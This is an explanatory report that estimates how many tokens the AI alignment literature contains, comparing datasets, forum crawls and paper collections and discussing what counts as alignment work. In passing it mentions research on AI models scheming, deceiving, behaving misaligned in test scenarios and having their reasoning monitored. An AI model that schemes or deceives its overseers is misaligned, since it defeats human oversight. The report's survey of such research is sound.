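# Estimating the total size of the AI alignment literature in tokens

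## What is counted and why the total matters

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend and keep them from causing harm while they do so. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) sorts the field's articles into five groups: agents that act in an environment; tools that turn an input into an output, such as language models; theoretical foundations; the learning of human values and preferences; and AI governance. More recent work listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* includes monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour and training models not to scheme (pursue hidden goals).

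Researchers disagree about what counts as alignment work. In the discussion of *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* (2026), one contributor accepted a distinction between making systems more aligned and detecting misalignment, but objected to the claim that people who do detection work are not "working on alignment". Any count of the literature has to decide whether to include work like this.

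Much of this writing never appears in a journal or at a conference. Kirchner and colleagues say that researchers want to exchange new ideas quickly, so they post them on the Alignment Forum (a curated discussion site that opened in 2018), on blogs, in newsletters and in shared notes, and give talks that are preserved as transcripts. Theoretical research tends to go to the Alignment Forum, usually under one name or a few, while applied research tends to go to the preprint server arXiv, where some papers have more than 60 authors. AI companies also publish on their own sites. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describes how AI agents devised training methods against problems such as deception and sycophancy. The same work also exists as a paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized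 Alignment Failures* (2026). Leaving out blogs would therefore miss a large part of the field, but including them without checking for duplicates would count some results twice.

This speed has left the literature scattered and hard to survey, for experienced readers as well as newcomers. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) warns, "No one has read all of this material, including us."

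### Tokens, context windows, inference time and retrieval

Language models process text in units called tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the usual rule that one token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, in English. By OpenAI's count, the sentence "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" has 11 tokens and the US Declaration of Independence has 1,695. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens. Capitalization and position affect the result, so "red" in the middle of a sentence, "Red" in the middle and "Red" at the start are three different tokens. Different models use different tokenizers, so they get different counts for the same text.

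The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can hold at once. It usually covers both the input and the output, so a model with a 10,000-token window that receives a 9,000-token document has 1,000 tokens left for its answer. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, equates two million tokens with about 25 novels.

Inference time is when people use a trained model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, but the model can still pick up new patterns from the text it is given. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability one of the most striking features of these systems. If a model finished training in June and a researcher publishes a paper in August, the weights contain nothing about the paper, but a user can paste it into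 the context window and ask questions about it.

Retrieval means searching a collection and placing only the selected passages or documents in the model's context window. If someone asks about shutting down an AI system that resists, a search program might pick ten 500-token passages from thousands of articles. The model then receives only those 5,000 tokens of the collection.

The alignment literature comes to roughly a hundred million tokens or more. The collection that Kirchner and colleagues assembled in 2022 held 89 million, including a good deal of general forum writing, and the field has grown since. A common context window holds one million tokens. At Transformer's rate, the literature would be about as long as 1,250 novels, and the window would hold between twelve and thirteen of them.

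### The case for supplying the literature

Developers train models on much of the public internet, and alignment writing is a tiny part of that training data. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books, academic papers and news. A hundred million tokens of alignment writing would be about one part in 300,000 of such a corpus. Developers can raise the share by repeating documents they value, but ten repetitions would bring it only to about one part in 30,000. A model trained this way may have learned the field poorly. If the literature is small enough, users could make up for that by supplying all of it at inference time.

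Text about AI in general is far more common. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of intelligent machines, such as HAL 9000, from their training data. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the data. A model can therefore have seen many stories and opinions about dangerous AI but little alignment research. The experiment also gives an idea of how much text it can take to change a model through training. When the researchers added about five billion tokens of synthetic stories and articles in which AI systems behave well, roughly 1% of the data, the model chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios instead of 45%. The added text was about fifty times as long as a literature of a hundred million tokens, but the experiment tested behaviour rather than knowledge, so it cannot settle how well a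 model learns a research field.

In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), the alignment theorist Abram Demski wrote that the models of the time were useful for programming, because a user could keep pointing out errors until the code worked. On technical alignment questions, however, Demski wrote, "I just get garbage." Some colleagues blamed a lack of training data on mathematical philosophy. Demski thought this might be important but doubted it was the whole explanation, and also blamed the models' habit of agreeing with users and repeating their points. One reader replied that scarce data was the cause, and that Stampy, a chatbot that retrieves alignment articles from a collection Jacques Thibodeau helped to build, partly solved the problem. Another pointed out that many safety researchers spend much of their time on ordinary machine learning and mathematics, where data is plentiful.

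Demski's complaint concerns models that are now more than two years old, so it may not describe current ones. By August 2026, the agents that Chen and colleagues studied could significantly reduce ten alignment failures. But their paper limits this result to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and warns that it may not carry over to open-ended research. Conceptual work like Demski's was not tested.

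*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) also gives data scarcity as one reason why even a capable model might fail to produce research at the level of the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback. The literature would give a model the existing examples, but papers and posts mostly record finished ideas and can't replace an expert who can explain why a new idea is wrong. Even with the whole literature, a model would still face the difficulty of evaluating research, which Carlsmith treats as potentially the more fundamental barrier. The UK AI Security Institute similarly worries that AI-generated research could contain errors that nobody detects, because much of alignment research consists of tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgement goes wrong in systematic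 ways.

There is good evidence that supplied text can make up for missing knowledge, at least on a small scale. *CL-bench* (2026) tests models on tasks that depend on expert-written material that is either absent from the public internet or very obscure. Without that material, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of 1,000 tasks. With the material in its context window, it solved 23.7% of the full benchmark.

### Can a model understand a field from its context window?

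Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, disputes a deeper assumption of the argument. In the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he claims that real understanding has to be in the weights and cannot come from the context window. He supports this with a thought experiment in which developers train a model on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

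A model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through a fixed number of layers. Later layers build on earlier ones, so the number of layers limits how many steps of understanding can follow one another in a pass. Linear algebra needs many such steps, since nobody can grasp eigenvectors without first grasping matrix multiplication. The model can write notes to itself, but its weights do not change between passes, so the notes are just more unfamiliar text on the next pass. A human student who spends weeks with the same books does change, and by the end can understand sentences that meant nothing at the start.

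A commenter addressed as Alex disagrees, and argues that when a model writes down a conclusion, the output of its last layers returns to its first layers as text, so the number of successive steps is no longer limited. Training could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, notice when one fails, and try another. The stored intermediate results of earlier tokens would then do the same job as updated weights. Alex concedes that current models are bad at this and claims only that it could plausibly work. Byrnes answers that a textbook already contains good explanations, and that notes only make the textbook longer. Byrnes also says that nobody has run the experiment.

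Byrnes's objection is weaker for alignment than for the imagined case, because alignment writing is rare in training data but not absent, and many of its concepts come from machine learning, economics or everyday language. The objection matters most for recent theoretical work that introduces several new concepts and defines each in terms of the others. For more ordinary uses, *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) argues that models are getting better at using notes and at finding dense information in long inputs, and that the result should be quite useful if this continues. But irrelevant notes can distract a model, and a context window full of alignment papers would contain a lot of irrelevant material. In an example from the same post, Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a note about an apple in conversations where it had no place, while Claude ignored it.

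None of these authors proposes giving a model the entire literature. Demski's respondent comes closest, but recommends selected passages. It is therefore an open question whether the entire literature would serve a model better than a good selection, and the question is practical only if the literature is small enough to give to a model.

### Four senses of "read in full"

"Read in full" can mean at least four things, and a literature of a given size may be readable in one sense but not in another.

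The least demanding is a full pass, in which the model reads every token once, over as many calls as necessary. With a hundred million tokens and a window of one million, this takes at least a hundred calls, and somewhat more in practice because instructions and answers also take up space in the window. If a post in the third batch refutes a paper in the eightieth, no call contains both, so the model can connect them only if someone carries notes from one call to the next.

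Reading the whole literature in a single context window would remove that difficulty, but an estimated hundred million tokens do not fit into a window of one million. The literature would still not fit if the estimate were ten times too high.

Pairwise reading lies between these and requires only that every two documents share a window once. One way to do this is to divide the literature into 200 blocks of half a million tokens, so that two blocks fill a window, and make a call for every pair. That comes to 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 calls and about 20 billion tokens of input, about 200 times as much as a full pass. Doubling the literature doubles the input for a full pass but roughly quadruples it for pairwise reading, so errors in the total matter most for pairwise reading. Even with this method, three documents that an argument depends on might never all share a window.

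These three senses describe where the text is. The fourth is that the model makes correct use of what it read, which arithmetic cannot establish. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the failures on *CL-bench* in detail in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*. With the full text in its window, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but fully completed only 22.6% of the tasks. Many failures were near misses. In about three quarters of the tasks that failed on exactly one requirement, the model broke a rule stated in the supplied text, such as a prescribed format or label, rather than missing a fact. In one example, a model has to report anomalies in a stream of events, and the documentation requires an exact warning phrase whenever an event number is skipped. A model that spots the gap but leaves out the phrase fails the task.

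Twelve methods for improving retrieval, self-correction or checking barely helped. Having the model first write out the rules it could find in the text and then check its answer against them did help, raising the share of solved tasks to 28.1%. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and newer models may well do better. But the texts in these tasks averaged only 10,400 tokens, about a hundredth of a common context window, so the length limit had little to do with the failures. Models can easily make the same kind of mistake with alignment writing, because authors often give a familiar word such as "deception" a special meaning early on and rely on it many pages later.

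## Existing collections of alignment writing and their totals

The 2022 token count appears to be the only one published for a collection meant to cover the whole field. Later collections are measured in documents, words or bytes. Their totals mean little without the selection rules, which vary. Some collections include every post on a forum, whatever its subject, while others include only papers that a person or a model judged relevant.

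### The 2022 dataset

Kirchner and colleagues built the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* because earlier catalogues of the field left out relevant sources, fell out of date or were not machine-readable. They collected posts from the Alignment Forum and from LessWrong, a larger forum about rationality, AI and many other subjects, on March 21, 2022 for their own analysis and again on June 4 for version 1.0, which they published. They left out posts tagged "event", which announce meetups.

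For papers on arXiv, they extended a bibliography from 2020 with two other reading lists, articles mentioned in the Alignment Newsletter, and articles they found themselves, then removed anything that was not about alignment. They were less strict with blogs and included every post from any blog they judged relevant, so the dataset contains 278 posts from Qualia Computing, a blog mainly about consciousness. For talks and interviews without a transcript, they used speech-to-text software and hired contractors to correct the results.

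The whole dataset comes to 89,240,129 tokens, 53,550,146 words or 351,757,163 characters. Kirchner and colleagues list the number of items from each source:

| Source | Items |
|---|---:|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Posts on blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| arXiv papers on alignment, chosen by hand (level-0) | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
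| Alignment Newsletter summaries | 420 |
| Reports and papers outside arXiv | 372 |
| Books | 23 |
| **Alignment items** | **6,062** |
| LessWrong posts | 28,252 |
| arXiv papers that level-0 papers cite (level-1) | 1,679 |
| arXiv papers on quantum physics | 1,000 |
| arXiv papers on AI that a classifier selected | 4,621 |
| **All items** | **41,614** |

The makers chose only about one in seven items as alignment writing. They collected the LessWrong posts, the level-1 papers and the quantum physics papers for comparison. They added the 4,621 papers in the last row later, after noticing that the number of alignment papers on arXiv seemed to fall after 2019 while posts on the Alignment Forum kept increasing. They suspected that they had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to find them.

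### How the classifier chose papers

The classifier uses a language model called SPECTER to turn a paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects get similar lists. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then converts the list into a score between 0 and 100%. Kirchner and colleagues trained the regression on 80% of the papers to tell level-0 papers, which they had accepted as alignment research, from level-1 papers, the other papers that level-0 papers cite. They kept the remaining 20% for testing.

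On the test papers, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.75, which means it scores a random level-0 paper above a random level-1 paper three times out of four. Guessing would get this right half the time. The task was hard because a reinforcement learning paper that alignment researchers cite can look much like one they wrote. The classifier was more reliable when the subjects were further apart, rejecting the quantum physics papers and accepting posts from the Alignment Forum.

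The collection's makers then scored every paper in arXiv's main AI section and added those that scored above 75%. They chose this cutoff after looking at the scores of Alignment Forum posts and at individual papers. With the added papers included, the number of alignment papers on arXiv grew about as fast as the number of Alignment Forum posts, as the makers had expected.

The result is a useful list of candidates but a poor count of alignment papers. About 30% of the papers used to build and test the classifier were alignment research, and the share in a general AI section is surely much lower, so even a small error rate lets in many irrelevant papers. If 1,000 of 50,000 papers were about alignment, and the classifier accepted half of these and 5% of the rest, it would add 500 alignment papers and 2,450 others. In an early version of their description, visible in a change by the contributor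 Daniel O'Connell, the dataset's later maintainers marked the added papers as "unlabeled" because nobody could verify that they were about alignment.

### What the 89 million tokens can include

Kirchner and colleagues give the token total below their list of sources but don't explain which rows it covers. This matters because the list includes quantum physics as well as alignment research. The word count and typical document lengths narrow down which rows the total could cover.

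The total of 53.6 million words is too large to come from the 6,062 alignment items alone. Of these, 4,466 are forum posts, blog posts, newsletter summaries and wiki entries. If they average 1,500 words, which is generous for newsletter summaries, they contain 6.7 million words. The other 1,596 items, mostly papers, reports and transcripts, would have to average about 29,000 words each to make up the remaining 46.9 million, and very few papers are that long.

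The total is also too small to include the full text of every item. LessWrong posts averaged 1,324 words in a May 2026 crawl. At that length, the 28,252 posts of 2022 would come to 37.4 million words. The 7,300 papers outside level-0 would add 36.5 million at only 5,000 words each. The sum, 73.9 million words, is well over the total and doesn't include any alignment items.

Two combinations fit the total. If it covers the alignment items and the LessWrong posts, 16.1 million words remain for the alignment items, or about 2,700 each, which is reasonable for a mixture of posts, papers and wiki entries. But the alignment items and the 7,300 other papers, without LessWrong, would also come to about 53 million words. Since the word counts fit both, the best evidence is the early description that O'Connell edited, which says the dataset contains the full text of papers labelled by hand as alignment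 research and no text for unlabelled ones. If the same rule applied in 2022, the total must include LessWrong. This is likely but not certain, because the description is of a later stage of the dataset.

The total can include few, if any, of LessWrong's comments. The comments came to about 96 million words by May 2026, and including even half of them would leave almost no room in the total for posts.

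On the more likely reading, most of the 89 million tokens are general forum writing. The selected alignment items make up about 30% of the words if LessWrong posts were as long on average in 2022 as in 2026, or 47% if they averaged only 1,000 words. That is 16 to 25 million words, a more useful estimate for 2022 than the total, although it depends on an average taken from another crawl. Even the upper figure leaves out part of the field, because some LessWrong posts are also about alignment.

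### The StampyAI dataset

Volunteers at StampyAI, the group behind the AISafety.info website, took over the 2022 dataset and used it for the chatbot mentioned in the previous section. In *AI Safety Chatbot*, they describe revising the dataset to focus "more on quality over quantity". They also set up a program to fetch new articles from chosen sources.

The Hugging Face description of the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* gives the dataset's size as 14,271 documents and 471,644,446 bytes. The volunteers replaced the full set of LessWrong posts with "selected posts" and added selected posts from the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), which covers charity, animal welfare and risks to humanity as well as AI. They do not explain how they chose the posts. They continued to copy whole blogs, and the sources now include OpenAI's research pages, the newsletter Import AI and the Transformer Circuits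 Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish. The dataset also includes recommended readings from an AI safety course, YouTube videos, and individual documents that people suggested.

StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* stores the texts in separate files, and their sizes give an idea of where the writing comes from:

| Source | Size (MB) | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| arXiv papers | 117.0 | 27% |
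| Alignment Forum | 80.2 | 18% |
| Individually chosen documents | 69.8 | 16% |
| LessWrong | 56.4 | 13% |
| Blogs | 56.0 | 13% |
| EA Forum | 28.7 | 7% |
| YouTube transcripts | 21.1 | 5% |
| Five smaller sources | 10.7 | 2% |
| **Total** | **439.9** | |

The three forums make up 38% of the data and arXiv makes up 27%, so a collection limited to arXiv would miss most of this text. Research papers as a whole have a larger share than 27%, because some of the individually chosen documents are also reports or papers.

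The files add up to about 440 million bytes, 7% less than the total in the description. The most likely reason is that the volunteers changed the files without updating the description, which was about three months older than the newest files. The document count may therefore also be slightly wrong. Each file also stores information about the documents, such as titles, authors and links, so it is larger than the text alone.

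Hugging Face displays the ages of files instead of their dates, so the snapshot is hard to date. A copy of the file list that appears to come from August 2024 puts the last upload nine months earlier, around November 2023. The blogs and YouTube transcripts were three months older. The fetching program evidently did not keep the public copy current for long, because a reader of *AI Safety Chatbot* later remarked that the dataset had not changed and that the chatbot did not cover some newer sites. In a 2026 forum discussion, a maintainer confirmed that the Hugging Face copy was out of date and recommended using the code that collects the texts instead. Anyone can run that code to build a newer collection, but no newer public version seems to exist. The maintainer also wanted to add comments, which the code did not yet collect.

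The revised dataset has about a third as many documents as the 2022 one but takes up more space, at 472 million bytes compared with 352 million characters. Some of the difference comes from metadata, such as links and abstracts. The volunteers also removed thousands of general forum posts, which tend to be short, and added research papers, books and reports, which are long.

Some off-topic texts remained after selection. *Self-Fulfilling Model Organisms*, a group of datasets on Hugging Face, contains texts from the StampyAI dataset with labels for how they relate to alignment. Those labelled "Unrelated" include an explanation of what an operation is in mathematics and a paper on planning algorithms. But the labels contain errors. For example, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* is also labelled "Unrelated", although Kirchner and colleagues cite it on the danger of AI that is not aligned with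 human values. The displayed rows are not a random sample, so they don't indicate how many texts are off-topic.

### A database of papers that Claude read

In 2026 a former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety built a database of papers published since 2020. Useful datasets and methods were hard to find by ordinary search, often because they were in little-known papers. The database was meant to summarize each paper in a record short enough that an AI system with a specific problem could look through all the records and decide which papers to read.

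The builder first asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to find as many AI safety papers as it could, along with existing lists of such papers, which produced about 350. About 8,000 papers cited at least three of these, and Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety. By the time the builder described the project, the database held close to 4,000 papers. The two stages account for about 3,350, and visitors can submit missing papers, which may explain part of the difference.

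Claude summarized and tagged each paper and recorded details such as its authors and year. It also scored novelty, practical applicability and the computing power required, but the builder advises against relying much on these scores. The builder started with Claude Opus 4.6 and switched to the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 after seeing how many papers there were. Sonnet read about 70% of the papers and Opus read the rest.

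Following citations is an efficient way to find papers, but it misses most blog posts and papers outside arXiv, which rarely appear in citation records. The results also depend on the first 350 papers. The builder acknowledges both biases, and also that the database has few papers from 2020 and 2021. That gap follows from the method, since a paper from 2020 can't cite a starting paper from 2024. Readers quickly found that the database lacked two papers from the Transformer Circuits Thread, because almost nobody had cited their arXiv versions, and that it had nothing from Distill, an online journal with interactive articles. The builder has since begun to add forum posts and blogs, starting from StampyAI's code.

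The database also casts doubt on the classifier's additions to the 2022 dataset. Kirchner and colleagues had 5,328 arXiv papers, 707 chosen by hand and 4,621 by the classifier. Four years later, after a period of rapid growth, a model that read the papers themselves had accepted fewer than 4,000. The comparison isn't exact, because the database begins in 2020 and the classifier also searched earlier papers. But the gap is hard to explain unless the classifier accepted many papers that a reader would reject or the citation method misses a large part of the field, and both are probably true.

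The collection's builder thinks that most of the papers are not substantive, and that many academics write them to get citations and good jobs rather than to reduce the risk from AI. A reader who agrees would want a much smaller collection. But this is a personal judgement, and the number of papers does not measure their quality.

### Collections for studies of the field

Several research teams have collected AI safety papers to study who writes them and what subjects they cover. Their totals differ widely, even for similar periods.

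*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. Its safety collection has 1,780 papers, gathered up to July 9, 2025. The researchers started with an existing set of peer-reviewed papers and added work by 35 laboratories and individual authors, including preprints from their websites. The collection therefore covers well-known groups better than new authors with no connection to them.

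*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds more papers by searching for keywords. The researchers listed 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, kept papers that matched at least one, and had a language model check whether each paper belonged. Of the 6,442 remaining papers, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and 609 matched both. This mixed group includes alignment papers that use just one ethics term. The number of safety papers is therefore 2,874 without the mixed group or 3,483 with it.

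*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) gives a much lower figure of 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. It includes only generative AI research with an author at one of a chosen group of AI companies and universities. The universities contributed 795 papers and the companies 383. The researchers took most papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, but had to copy Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' websites because OpenAlex omits papers that companies publish only there. Other counts of alignment papers that rely on a catalogue have the same problem.

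The largest figure, 69,290 papers, includes work outside alignment. It is the number of papers that *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted by subject, and one class is for papers with no safety, ethics or reliability focus. Another class, on highly capable AI systems, covers alignment but also misuse and help with chemical or biological weapons. *Whose Safety?* collected 69,344 papers and dropped only 54, all because the abstract was missing or too short.

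*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* also relies mainly on titles and abstracts. Abstracts are enough for sorting papers and can help estimate how many exist, but a token count requires the papers' lengths, which have to come from another source.

### Crawls of the forums

The LessWrong crawl of May 2026, a program's systematic copy of the site, contains 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments, not filtered by subject. It covers posts that any visitor could see, including imported ones from as early as 2005, but leaves out drafts, unlisted posts and "shortform" posts, which are quick notes. It includes 2,095 event announcements, a type of post that Kirchner and colleagues left out.

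Posts average 1,324 words and comments 106. Multiplying these by the counts gives about 60.8 million words of posts and 96.1 million words of comments. The comments contain about 58% more words than the posts, and whether to include them affects the forum's total more than almost any other choice. Few alignment collections contain comments, even though the best objection to a post may be in its comments.

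The median post has 577 words, but a small number of long posts supplies much of the text. Multiplying the number of posts by the median would therefore give 26.5 million words instead of 60.8 million. The crawl also stores posts with their formatting code, at an average of 19,154 characters per post, or more than 14 per word, so a token count of the raw files would be far too high.

The forum total includes a great deal of writing unrelated to AI, such as "Does Big Business Hate Your Family?" and "What are objects that have made your life better?", alongside alignment posts such as "A very crude deception eval is already passed". The total is therefore useful as an upper limit on LessWrong's contribution to the alignment literature.

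Harley-ml's *lesswrong*, a second LessWrong collection, is the only one here besides the 2022 dataset with a published token count. It contains 26,517 posts, with 53,966,975 words and 96,399,665 tokens, counted with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The posts date from 2009 onward, but Harley-ml does not say when the copy was made or how the posts were chosen. The average post has 2,035 words, over 50% more than in the crawl of May 2026. The crawl has 19,416 more posts but only about 6.8 million more words, or some 350 words for each extra post. If the two copies were made at roughly the same time, Harley-ml probably left out most of the short posts and links to other sites. If Harley-ml's copy is much older, part of the difference comes from posts written since.

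By coincidence, this collection's word count is within 1% of the 2022 dataset's. Its token count is 8% higher, perhaps because the makers used different tokenizers.

A May 2026 crawl of the EA Forum contains 8,913 posts and 49,744 comments. The posts average 1,557 words and total about 13.9 million. This total is a minimum, because the crawl's maker describes it as a subset, limited to what the program could find through the forum's public interface, and does not estimate how much is missing. Matt Brooks copied all posts and comments from 2024 and 2025 for a fellowship on AI and human reasoning, and offers to share the data. Comparing the two collections for those years would show how incomplete the May 2026 crawl is. Most of the forum is again about other subjects, from giving pledges to animal welfare.

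The Alignment Forum is the most important of the three sites here because its editors limit it to alignment. The most recent published count of its posts appears to be 2,138, from 2022. The forum was already publishing hundreds of posts a year by then, so that count must now be much too low. StampyAI's file from about November 2023 is 80.2 million bytes but has no post count. Since Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, the LessWrong crawl should contain most of the posts missing from the 2022 count, mixed with posts on other subjects.

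### The totals side by side

The word totals for the two forum crawls are products of the published counts and averages. All other figures are the makers' own.

| Collection | Date | Scope | Unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Kirchner and colleagues | 2022 | Alignment writing, probably with all LessWrong posts except events | Tokens | 89,240,129 |
| StampyAI | About November 2023 | Selected papers, posts, books and transcripts; whole blogs | Documents | 14,271 |
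| | | | Bytes | 471,644,446 |
| Database read by Claude | 2026 | AI safety papers since 2020, mostly from arXiv | Papers | Close to 4,000 |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | March 2025 | Safety and reliability papers from chosen institutions | Papers | 1,178 |
| *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* | July 2025 | Peer-reviewed safety papers, and preprints from known groups | Papers | 1,780 |
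| *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* | 2025 | Papers that match only safety terms | Papers | 2,874 |
| *Whose Safety?* | 2026 | AI papers on all subjects | Papers | 69,290 |
| LessWrong crawl, posts | May 2026 | All public posts except shortform | Words | About 60.8 million |
| LessWrong crawl, comments | May 2026 | Comments on those posts | Words | About 96.1 million |
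| Harley-ml | Undated | LessWrong posts, selection unexplained | Tokens | 96,399,665 |
| EA Forum crawl, posts | May 2026 | Part of the public posts | Words | About 13.9 million |

Adding these rows together would overcount the literature, even after converting them all to tokens, because many of the same texts appear in several collections. StampyAI built its dataset from the 2022 dataset. Most of the LessWrong posts that Kirchner and colleagues copied must also be in the May 2026 crawl, and many are probably in Harley-ml's set as well. A well-known paper on deceptive models could be in every paper collection in the table, and a forum post summarizing it may be in three more collections.

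Subtracting one row from another doesn't measure growth either. The 2022 dataset has 41,614 items and its successor has 14,271, although the field grew, because StampyAI's volunteers had changed the rules for what to include. Among these collections, the LessWrong posts come closest to a fair comparison over time. There were 28,252 in 2022 and 45,933 in May 2026, but the later figure includes 2,095 event announcements that must be removed before comparing the two. That leaves 43,838 posts, 55% more than in 2022.

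## Deciding what counts as alignment literature and removing duplicates

*An Alignment Journal*, by the founders of a new journal, calls "AI alignment" a broad and often contested label. The founders plan to begin with conceptual and theoretical work. One reader objected that their real subject is "theoretical AI safety", because much of this work isn't about alignment itself, though it may help with alignment later.

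The definition of alignment literature can change the number of papers by a factor of ten. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, counts any research that aims to make AI systems work as intended in the real world with few harmful side effects. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the total at about 45,000 English-language articles from 2018 to 2023. The database of papers that Claude read covers a similar number of years and holds nearly 4,000. Its citation method misses some papers, but ETO's definition includes work that few alignment researchers would count. For example, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* describes groups of papers on algorithmic fairness and gender bias.

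ETO's definition would leave out part of the alignment literature. According to *How we define AI safety*, it normally excludes research agendas and is less likely to include papers that mainly reframe a problem, as many theoretical posts on the Alignment Forum do.

### Which subjects to include

Governance research asks which laws, standards and agreements could keep AI development safe. It made up 383 (12%) of the 3,201 articles that Kirchner and colleagues sorted into groups. It also depends on technical work, since a law that requires companies to test their models for deception is only as effective as the tests. But policy writing overlaps with law, economics and foreign affairs, with no obvious boundary. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, by ETO's parent organization CSET, observes that "AI safety" has come to mean mainly technical research. *Shallow review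 of technical AI safety, 2025*, by Arb Research, leaves out policy, strategy and misuse.

The choice of source can determine what counts as alignment literature without anyone noticing. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, excluding one conference's 2026 edition, which had not yet taken place. The model classified 2,328 papers as AI safety, but only 26 of these as policy and governance, presumably because people who write about policy rarely submit to these conferences.

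Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was the largest group in that count, with 657 papers. A good reason to include it is that knowing what a model represents internally would help people catch it lying. But much of this work would interest any scientist who studies neural networks, and a paper on how a model adds two numbers may never mention safety.

Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* lists research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They include work if this kind of safety motivated it and it has something substantial to add. Robustness research, which tries to keep AI systems working when their inputs are unusual or hostile, led to a long argument about the list. A commenter addressed as Jacob noticed that it contained a robustness paper called AugMix but not another paper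 from the same year by the same first author, which had four times as many citations. Jacob argued that the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind.

The maintainer who replied thought such research would happen even if nobody worried about transformative AI, and preferred to drop most of DeepMind's similar papers rather than add everyone else's. Jacob answered that the same work from a small safety institute would surely have been on the list. The maintainer agreed that it shouldn't be listed. Jacob also suggested including early papers that opened a useful line of research. The maintainer liked the idea but, as a layman, could not tell which papers those were.

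Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) starts its study of the field from four papers on this and related methods, each with more than 1,000 citations. *AI Alignment* (2023), a large survey, has a chapter on learning from feedback. A collection without these papers would be hard to call complete, but including all work of this kind would add a lot of text, because companies use the same methods to make ordinary products more helpful. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on improving models this way.

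Excluding interpretability, adversarial robustness and "alignment training" (the category closest to RLHF) would cut the conference total from 2,328 papers to 916. A reasonable rule is to judge each text by its main subject. This keeps the papers that introduced RLHF as a way to align models, and drops a paper that only uses it to improve a chatbot's summaries. The core literature consists of the papers and posts that pass this test, without their comments.

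### Which kinds of text to include

The broad literature adds blogs, reports, books, newsletters, transcripts and comments about alignment. Some comments contain important objections, such as those in the dispute about AugMix, but many only thank the author or ask a small question, and the LessWrong crawl has about 20 comments for every post. A compromise that takes less work is to include only comments from the Alignment Forum. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, the site had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments shortly before its third anniversary, or between four and five comments per post.

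Reference lists show which earlier work a claim depends on, but they repeat the same titles across papers. The 54 references in Kirchner and colleagues' paper fill more than three of its first sixteen pages. Appendices are harder to leave out because they often contain the prompts, definitions and data that a reader needs to judge an experiment. CSET, for example, gives its full list of search terms in an appendix. But in papers on language models, an appendix can also contain dozens of pages of sample outputs.

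Code can show what a method does when the paper is vague. Arb Research publishes the code and data behind its review, so others can check how it found papers. But code often comes with settings and data files far longer than the paper. The best solution is to count main text, references, appendices and code separately, so that readers can choose which to include in the total.

Talks and interviews can record ideas and doubts that never appear in a paper. Kirchner and colleagues included 12 interviews with AI researchers, for example. But most talks present work that is also available in writing, and they usually use more words. Since the wording differs, a program that looks for copied text won't detect the overlap.

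Most collections are limited to English. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, and its *Documentation* warns that its sources miss many Chinese journals. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, left out 13 papers because they were not available in English, compared with 128 that passed its initial screening. This suggests a loss of about a tenth, but the real loss may be larger if the search favoured English. Including other languages would take more work, because translations would have to be matched to their English originals to avoid counting them twice, and the people who judge relevance would have to read every language involved.

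### Ways of selecting texts

Experts who read each paper make few obvious mistakes, but they can only judge the papers they find. Riedel and Deibel found papers mainly by asking safety organizations for their work and checking the references of review articles, so they could easily have missed papers by independent researchers. A personal list also reflects its owner's interests. The writer Gwern's *'AI safety' tag* mixes research papers with news articles, science fiction and a study of driverless-car crashes.

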